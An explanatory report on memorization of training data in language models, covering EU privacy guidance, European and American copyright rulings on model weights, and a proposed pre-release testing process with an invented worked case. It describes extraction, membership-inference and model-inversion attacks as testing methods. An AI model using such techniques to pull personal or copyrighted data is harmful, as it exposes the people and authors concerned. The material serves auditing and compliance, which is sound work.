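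The EDPB treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone will extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Some models can't qualify as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

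Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", which is much stricter than requiring a low average. If a model trained on records of a million people reliably outputs one person's phone number and nobody else's, the average leak rate is one in a million, but the model isn't anonymous. Random sampling can't rule this out, since finding no leaks among 3,000 of those people would still be consistent with about 1,000 leaks in the full million.

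The term "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice applied it to identification that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. The EDPB doesn't express this as a number of queries or a percentage.

The testing regulators expect depends on how the model is released. They may ask for less evidence about a model that only employees can use than about one that anyone can download. But the assessment should also cover direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure, so the developer of a hosted model has to consider what a thief could extract from the weights. An output filter doesn't prevent that extraction, though it may reduce what users can obtain through queries.

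The EDPB names several attacks that a developer could test:

- membership inference, and attribute inference, which tries to work out an unknown fact about a person;
- regurgitation and exfiltration of training data;
- model inversion and reconstruction, which try to rebuild training data from the model.

Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attack tested, as the EDPB points out. Regulators should also look for documents that record:

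- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and the data protection officer's advice;
- the threat model, and the measures taken for each source of training data;
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, with an analysis of its effect;
- measurements of the likelihood of re-identification;
- who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and what they found;
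- what the developer told companies that deploy the model about the remaining risks.

A model that isn't anonymous may still be lawful, but its developer needs a legal basis for using the personal data in it. If the developer's documents don't show that its measures worked, a regulator can find that it failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. Evidence of anonymity matters most for a developer that trained on personal data unlawfully. The EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data.

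Few general-purpose language models could meet this standard, because researchers have recovered real contact details from several models trained on web text. The EDPB adopted the opinion in December 2024, when its work program also included guidelines on anonymization and on data scraping for generative AI.

### Are the weights a copy?

EU copyright law gives authors control over reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights can be an unlawful copy.

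In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. It argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court largely ruled for GEMA. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, it found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of the model and that memorizing them was itself reproduction. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, which is the same reasoning that testers formalize with matched controls.

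The exception for text and data mining lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyze them unless the owner objects. The Munich court held that this exception does not cover memorization, so OpenAI could not rely on it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the song lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

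A developer can't fully comply with such an order by filtering outputs, because the copy remains in the weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests filters, licenses and retraining, but only a license or successful retraining would deal with the stored copy.

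In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Getty had to show that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", that Stability had imported or dealt in it, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe that it was infringing. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim, writing that the weights do not store Getty's works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

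The rulings conflict less than they seem to because the courts considered different evidence and arguments. The Munich court had outputs that matched particular lyrics. Getty argued that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy, so its case did not depend on extracting particular photographs. The judge's description of the weights can't be true of every training image, since researchers extracted about a hundred near-identical copies of training images from one version of Stable Diffusion in 2023. A future claimant with a successful extraction test could raise a different question in an English court.

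Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). That month, the High Court in London let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt quotes a judge as saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that Getty then took the case to the Court of Appeal.

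### A European case about chatbot answers

The Munich court expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify some of these questions in *Like Company v Google*, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In that case, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Clarification now looks less likely, because *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the judges not to answer the questions about training. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and does not regard training as an "online use", the only kind of use that the publisher's right covers. In case the court answers those questions anyway, Szpunar also gives the view that EU law generally permits training under the text and data mining exception.

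The rest of the advice concerns articles that Gemini finds on the web while answering. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot may freely repeat the facts in an article. But it can infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall, or if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is liable if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

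The publisher's own example shows how this standard would work. Someone asked Gemini to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the answer described a 25-meter pool and public criticism, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar concluded that the answer did not appear to infringe. However, a close paraphrase could infringe even if it shared no long run of words with the original, and a developer who searches outputs only for verbatim matches would miss it.

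The opinion doesn't bind the court, whose judges began deliberating in November 2026. If they follow it, they will not decide whether memorized text in a model's weights is a reproduction.

### The American argument about effort

According to Lemley and Cooper, more than 100 pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, and most of them are about training. Courts have generally rejected claims that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on a work. No American court has yet decided whether a model that memorized a work contains a copy of it.

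US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. If weights meet this definition, a company that publishes them may be distributing copies of every work the model memorized. A court can also order a company to destroy infringing copies, which could mean destroying the model.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized, because extracting the text only reveals what the model already contains. By their definition, text counts as memorized no matter how hard it is to reconstruct.

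Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a narrower, functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They find little help in the statute or earlier cases, because courts have never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. They are predicting what courts will do under current law, and they call the likely result unsatisfying as policy, so their paper does not directly contradict the other one, with which it shares an author. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

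The difference matters for a book such as *The Da Vinci Code*, because Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of it but would produce only about an eighth of it word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Under the functional approach, a court might ignore most of the memorized text, and perhaps all of it if 100,000 tries isn't "straightforward". The approach is sensible in that text nobody can get out of a model can't replace sales of the book. But it makes the legal status of the same weights depend on the best extraction method available, so a model that was held to contain no copy might be held to contain one after someone publishes a better attack.

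Extraction tests already matter to fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Meta's expert used prompts designed to force copying and could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The judge relied on this in finding that Llama did not let users read the books. Llama 3.1 70B barely memorized *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. The same test would have extracted much more text from *Harry Potter*.

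Output filters also matter more in this setting than they did in the Munich case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude gave users infringing copies, and the judge noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. The court held that the training was fair use but treated Anthropic's library of pirated books separately.

The pending motions in New York ask the court to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use. Rijo describes excerpts from 20 supporting briefs, including one from the US government, that OpenAI published in October 2026. In one, a trade association argues that developers analyze works during training instead of copying them for people to read. Evidence that a model can reproduce the works weakens that argument. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, argues that the training was probably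 fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching and reproducing web pages probably isn't. The court could therefore rule for OpenAI on training but leave open the claims about outputs and the status of the weights.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers who sign the copyright chapter of the accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation.

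These commitments apply whether the developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. A filter only in the developer's chatbot therefore does little to meet them if business customers receive the model without it. However, the code doesn't prescribe an extraction test or a maximum rate of copying, and it doesn't require developers to publish their results.

The public summary covers public datasets, private data, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and data processing. For scraped data, the official template requires large developers to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. The list could help a publisher find out whether a developer scraped its site, but it doesn't identify individual articles or show how many copies of each were in the training data. The template doesn't require memorization results, although the developers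 of Apertus volunteered a claim about them.

In practice, a summary may reveal even less. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) evaluated Google's summary for a model released in April 2026. The summary was nearly identical to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Using its own grading method, the lab gave the summary 59.5% for transparency and 53.6% for usefulness. The section on public datasets scored 6.9% for transparency and zero for usefulness, because Google described them as covering "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" instead of listing the large datasets, as the template asks. An author can't use such a description to find out whether a particular work was in the training data or to choose prompts for an extraction test.

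### Standards without numbers

These standards depend on how much effort extraction takes, how likely it is, and how much of a work the model outputs. None of them sets a numerical limit on memorization or leakage.

The effort needed to extract data matters most under the EDPB's test, which considers the means people are reasonably likely to use, and under Lemley and Cooper's functional approach. Neither specifies how many queries are too many. A plainly worded request for lyrics is easy by any standard, but it is much less clear how a court would treat 10,000 automated attempts, which may cost an attacker very little, or a prompt that gets around a model's refusals.

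Likelihood also means different things in different settings. The low rate at which ChatGPT copies news articles in ordinary conversations may help OpenAI's case in New York. But OpenAI could not use that rate to answer the EDPB's question about the most exposed person, or as a defense in Munich if the appeal court agrees that the weights already contain a copy.

In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that copying an 11-word extract from a newspaper article could be reproduction if those words expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The standard extraction test counts only matches more than three times as long, so a model could pass it and still produce extracts long enough to infringe. Lowering the minimum to 11 words would count many phrases that a model could guess without having memorized them, and a lawyer would still have to judge which of the remaining matches are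 original enough to be protected.

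## What should a release clearance process include?

No law or industry standard sets out how a developer should clear a model for release. Developers already take some of the steps below, at least for other risks. Regulators and researchers recommend others, and the rest are inferences from how the tests perform.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep a searchable inventory of the training data | EU privacy regulators expect records for each source; the rest is inference |
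| 2. Reserve controls and plant canaries before training | Researchers recommend it |
| 3. Write down tests, query budgets and pass marks before seeing results | Recommended for models trained with differential privacy; inference for others |
| 4. Test checkpoints and the final weights | Established practice for final weights; inference for checkpoints |
| 5. Test the complete product | Established practice for harmful content; inference for copied text |
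| 6. Repair and retest | Inference |
| 7. Have someone outside the training team decide | Established practice for some testing of harmful content; inference for this decision |
| 8. Record the remaining risk | EU privacy regulators recommend it |
| 9. Monitor the release and reopen the decision | Inference |

### Before training

The inventory should let staff search the training data for any string of text. For each document, it should record the source, the license, any personal details, the number of exact and near copies, and when the document appears in training. Without these records, a developer can't sample each kind of data separately or trace a leaked passage to its source. Staff should count copies across the whole dataset, because a licensed news article may also appear on fifty scraped websites.

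Three sensitivity labels are enough: text that anyone may copy, text under copyright or contract, and private text. Users' conversations should be labeled private. Google's EU summary for Gemma 4 lists chats with Gemini Apps among the user data that Google uses to train AI models. One person may have hundreds of chats, so the inventory should group private records by person.

The developer then sets aside a random share of each source as controls and removes near copies of them from every other source. For private data, the developer holds out all of a person's records together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model. Because the canaries are invented, staff can read and repeat them without exposing anyone.

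### Fixing the tests in advance

The settings of an extraction test can change its result several-fold. When Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma five tries at each passage instead of one, the exact-match rate rose from 7.6% to 9.8%. When they also allowed edits to as many as 20% of the tokens, the rate was 21.9%. With 75-token suffixes and exact matching, it was 4.3%. A developer who ran all these tests could truthfully report a rate as low as 4.3% or as high as 21.9% by publishing only one of them.

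Dreben's *Two numbers from VaultGemma* proposes borrowing a practice from clinical trials, in which researchers name the outcome they will measure before they see the data. The developer of a model trained with differential privacy would publish a signed document containing the formal privacy claim, the technical details needed to check it, and the tests the developer accepts as binding. Each test would come with a threat model (who the attacker is and what they know), a query budget and a decision threshold. An outside auditor who ran one of these tests would publish a second signed document, a "probe receipt", linked to the first.

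The receipts would report either evidence of leakage or, for some canary audits, a lower bound on epsilon, but never that a model had passed. When Dreben filled in the form for VaultGemma from public materials, six items were missing, including the sampling rate and the exact revision of the published weights. Anyone repeating a test needs the revision to know that they have the same model.

The reasoning applies equally to models without differential privacy. A developer who doesn't want to reveal which records it will test can publish a hash of the plan and use it later to prove that nobody changed the plan.

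To choose a pass mark for a single passage, the developer decides how many tries an outsider might make, n, and what chance of success is acceptable, c. The highest acceptable probability per try is then:

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) ≈ c/n

If an attacker makes 1,000 tries and the acceptable chance of extracting a secret is 1%, the model's probability of producing it on each try should be at most one in 100,000. For a secret that someone would try ten million times to get, the limit at the same 1% chance is one in a billion. Short secrets should have a pass mark based on rank, such as "not among the 100 most likely guesses", because an attacker can list the most likely account numbers in order instead of sampling them.

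In almost any large model, some passages will exceed the limit, so the developer also has to set the largest share of such passages it will accept. A second, lower threshold can serve as a warning. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the model met the "alert threshold" for cyberattack skills but did not reach the level that the company treats as critical. A developer testing for leakage could test a larger sample if the model crosses the lower threshold and block the release if it crosses the higher one.

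### Testing the weights and the product

Testing checkpoints can catch a leaking record early, but the developer still has to test the final weights of every version it publishes, because a clean result for a chat model doesn't clear the base model. Gemma 4, for example, comes in five sizes, each as a base model and a chat model, according to Google DeepMind. That makes ten sets of weights, not counting the compressed versions for phones and laptops.

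Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes running all the content-safety tests without safety filters. Leakage tests on the weights should use the same setup.

For the product test, developers can reuse replies from safety tests they already run. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content on prompts that resembled real traffic, with identifying details removed. Searching the same replies for training text would show how often the model copies it in ordinary use.

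### Deciding, recording and reopening

The training team has a deadline and an interest in a clean result, so it shouldn't judge borderline cases. For harmful content, Google DeepMind used specialist testers from outside the team that developed Gemini 3 Pro, and the model had to meet launch thresholds for child safety that separate experts had written. A developer could also use outside testers and thresholds written by separate experts for leakage. Whoever makes the release decision should be able to refuse and should not count an inconclusive test as a pass.

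The record should identify the exact weights and settings tested, give the upper bound for each kind of data, list the attacks nobody tried, and explain the decision. It should also include a dated list of corrections, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". That caveat was about alignment tests, but a leakage record should include it too.

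The developer should reopen the decision when any of these happens:

- someone publishes a better extraction method;
- a user or rights holder reports a copied passage;
- the developer changes the filters, sampling settings or later training;
- customers gain new access, such as token probabilities or fine-tuning;
- someone steals the weights.

A developer that reopens the release decision for a hosted model can add a filter or withdraw the model. It can't do either for copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, and the base version of Gemma 4 31B alone had 803,209 downloads in one month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The developer of an open-weight model can still stop distributing the weights, warn users and fix the next version.

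### How the release type changes the standard

The pass marks in this table are inferences, offered as starting points. "Protected" means text under copyright or contract.

| Release | What outsiders can do | Starting pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Send prompts, up to a limit | With filters on, under 0.5% of protected passages obtainable within that limit |
| API that returns token probabilities | Also calculate how likely a given text is | The same with filters off, and under 1% of training records identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
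| Open weights | Make unlimited tries, remove filters, fine-tune | Under 0.5% of protected passages obtainable in 1,000 tries, before and after fine-tuning on harmless text |
| Model fine-tuned on private records | Use what they already know about a person | No real secret easier to obtain than held-out ones, and an upper bound below 1% for leaked canaries |
| Published synthetic data | Search the files or train a model on them | No real personal details in the files, and planted canaries no easier to identify than held-out ones |

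When a release fits more than one row, the marks in all of those rows apply. A hospital that publishes the weights of a model fine-tuned on patient notes has to meet the marks for both open weights and private records.

An API that returns probabilities needs a stricter test than a chat product because those probabilities can reveal in a few queries what would otherwise take thousands of tries to find. A developer who doesn't need to return probabilities can avoid this added risk by leaving them out.

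An audit of synthetic data has to use the files the developer will release. Mitchell and colleagues always generated 100,000 synthetic emails, so their results don't show how much more a larger batch would reveal.

### A worked case

In this invented example, a company wants to publish the weights of a chat model. The training data includes web text and a licensed archive of two million news articles that the license forbids the company to redistribute. The company then fine-tuned the model on 60,000 customer support tickets.

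For web and news text, a hit is a passage where the model has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the next 50 tokens with no more than five edits. This threshold corresponds to the allowed 1% chance of success in 1,000 tries. The bounds are 95% upper bounds.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web text | 30,000 passages | Bound below 0.5% | 60 hits (bound 0.25%) | Pass |
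| Random news articles | 10,000 passages | Bound below 0.5% | 31 hits (bound 0.42%) | Pass |
| News articles with over 100 copies online | 3,000 passages | Bound below 2% | 38 hits (bound 1.7%) | Pass |
| The same articles, after fine-tuning on harmless text | 3,000 passages | Bound below 2% | 213 hits (7.1% of the sample) | Fail |
| Account numbers in support tickets | All 9,000 | None among the 100 likeliest guesses | None | Pass |
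| Canary tickets | 500 planned, 40 left | Bound below 1% | None leaked (bound 7.2%) | Inconclusive |

The company took each news passage from a different article. It allowed a higher rate for widely copied articles because anyone can already read them on many other sites.

Chat training had hidden much of the memorized news text, and a little fine-tuning on unrelated material brought it back. Guessing can't explain the 213 hits, because the same test on 3,000 held-out articles produced one hit before fine-tuning and one after. The company wouldn't have to pass this test if it were only launching a hosted service that nobody could fine-tune.

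The canary tickets contained invented secrets, such as door codes, in free text because software can't reliably find such secrets in real tickets. The canary tickets all followed one template, so a deduplication step deleted 460 of the 500. Finding no leaks among the remaining 40 is consistent with a leak rate of up to 7.2%. The company needed at least 300 canaries to meet its pass mark.

Fine-tuning on 60,000 tickets costs little, so the company repeats it, adding 500 canaries after deduplication. None leak, and the bound on the leak rate falls to 0.6%. Because the weights have changed, the company also repeats the other tests and gets similar results.

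The privacy officer, who doesn't report to the training team, rejects publishing the weights but approves a hosted service, provided the complete product passes its own test. The officer records that up to 1.7% of passages from widely copied articles may be obtainable without a filter, and that the decision must be reopened if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. To publish the weights, the company would have to remove near copies of the articles and retrain, or find an unlearning method that survives the same fine-tuning. Either way, it would have to retest on articles it hasn't used before.

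### What developers publish

Model reports used to include memorization rates regularly. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* cites earlier reports of these rates for PaLM, Gemini, Gemma and Llama 3, and charts Gemma 3's rates beside those of previous Google models.

Google also tested VaultGemma later in 2025 and reported a rate of zero, but it gives no rate for copied text or personal details in the Gemma 4 technical report or in the model cards for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the Gemma 4 report, Google DeepMind describes filtering the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation" and to remove certain personal information. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to the Gemini 3 Pro card for information on training data.

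The safety policies in the Gemma 3 report prohibit revealing personal information that could lead to harm, such as social security numbers. The lists of harms for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro don't mention this.

Google may still run these tests and keep the results private. But a description of filtering can't show whether it worked, and nobody outside the company can tell from these documents whether Gemma 4 memorized more or less than Gemma 3. Publishing such results is still possible in 2026, since the Swiss developers of Apertus reported theirs in detail, including the failures.

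The EU's training-data summaries don't have to include memorization results, and they may be published after the model is released. The first version of Google's summary for Gemma 4 is dated July 31, 2026, while the AI Accountability Lab gives the model's publication date as April 2.

### Off-the-shelf scanners

A developer can also use a ready-made scanner such as garak, an open-source program that sends a model prompts designed to expose known weaknesses. Its leakreplay module tests whether the model reproduces training data. One of the module's probes, LiteratureCloze, gives the model a passage from a book with a name removed, and garak checks whether the answer contains that name.

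AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that Google's Gemma 3n E4B supplied the missing name from a book passage in 31 of 256 attempts (12%) and passed the other 225. The 12% isn't a memorization rate, because a model can learn who appears in a famous scene from reviews and summaries without being able to reproduce a sentence of the book. The reported result also has no matched controls to show how often the model would guess right. A model could also fail to supply a name and still continue the passage word for word.

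The scanner needs no access to the training data and takes little work, so a developer can run it on every new build and investigate if the number of failures jumps. The scanner can't clear a model for release, because its fixed set of passages doesn't include the developer's own licensed archives or customer records.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to a clearance process is its cost, but building the inventory, reading hits by hand and delaying a launch cost far more than the computing. In the worked case, the four tests on web and news text cover 46,000 passages. Searching each passage for near copies takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs of 50 tokens, so the whole search is equivalent to generating about 46 million tokens. By comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts that model's text data at more than 10 trillion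 tokens.

These costs recur with every release, and releases are frequent. Google DeepMind's model card page lists 16 Gemini model cards published or updated between February and November 2026. A developer can reuse the inventory, controls and pass marks for each new version, but not the results. It can also test the largest model in a family fully and the smaller ones more briefly, since larger models trained on the same data usually memorize more. The Gemma Team used a similar shortcut when testing Gemma 3 for dangerous capabilities.

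Publishing the results could help attackers. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which scores the company's openness, Google argues that detailed reporting on training data can facilitate "privacy-related attacks". This is a good reason to withhold extractable passages and the name of the customer dataset that leaks most, but not the overall rate, which Google itself charted for Gemma 3. The developer can give the detailed results to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Stanford CRFM awards a point for third-party access to training data if a developer names at least one financially independent organization with direct access, and Google scored zero.

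Developers also have an incentive to test weakly, since a weak test takes less work and finds less memorization. Writing the plan in advance stops a developer from choosing the best of several results, but not from planning an easy test. Google could have registered its uniform sample for VaultGemma in advance and still reported zero memorization. Diwan and colleagues therefore want developers to report both an average rate and a worst-case rate. Publishing the plan before the results would also let outsiders object to a weak test while it could still be changed.

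An outside auditor can do more if the developer brings them in before training. Dreben notes that no mature method lets an outsider audit a finished model that was trained from scratch with differential privacy, because the existing methods require adding test records, called canaries, to the training data. An auditor could write the canaries, choose at random which ones the developer plants, and keep the held-out ones secret until the model is finished. The developer then couldn't tune the model to pass, and the auditor wouldn't need to see any real records. Dreben doesn't settle what would persuade developers to agree to binding tests, but suggests that regulation, industry custom or pressure from business customers might.

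The hardest objection to answer is that a developer may have to hand over to a publisher, in court, any written result showing that its model reproduces the publisher's articles. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against running the test. The news publishers suing OpenAI already rely on testimony about its internal search tools. Google seems aware of the risk. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states, in a footnote to its definition of the memorization rate, that it does not mean to imply that a model contains a copy of its training data.

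Memorized text stays in the weights whether or not the developer tests for it, and if the weights are public, a publisher can hire an expert to run the test. A developer without results also has no evidence to give a European privacy regulator who asks whether a model is anonymous. In court, a record of a failure followed by a repair would probably look better than no record. These reasons to test are strongest for open-weight models and for companies that expect regulators to ask. The developer of a closed model that outsiders can't test properly may still decide that it is safer not to know, and only a legal duty to test would change that decision.
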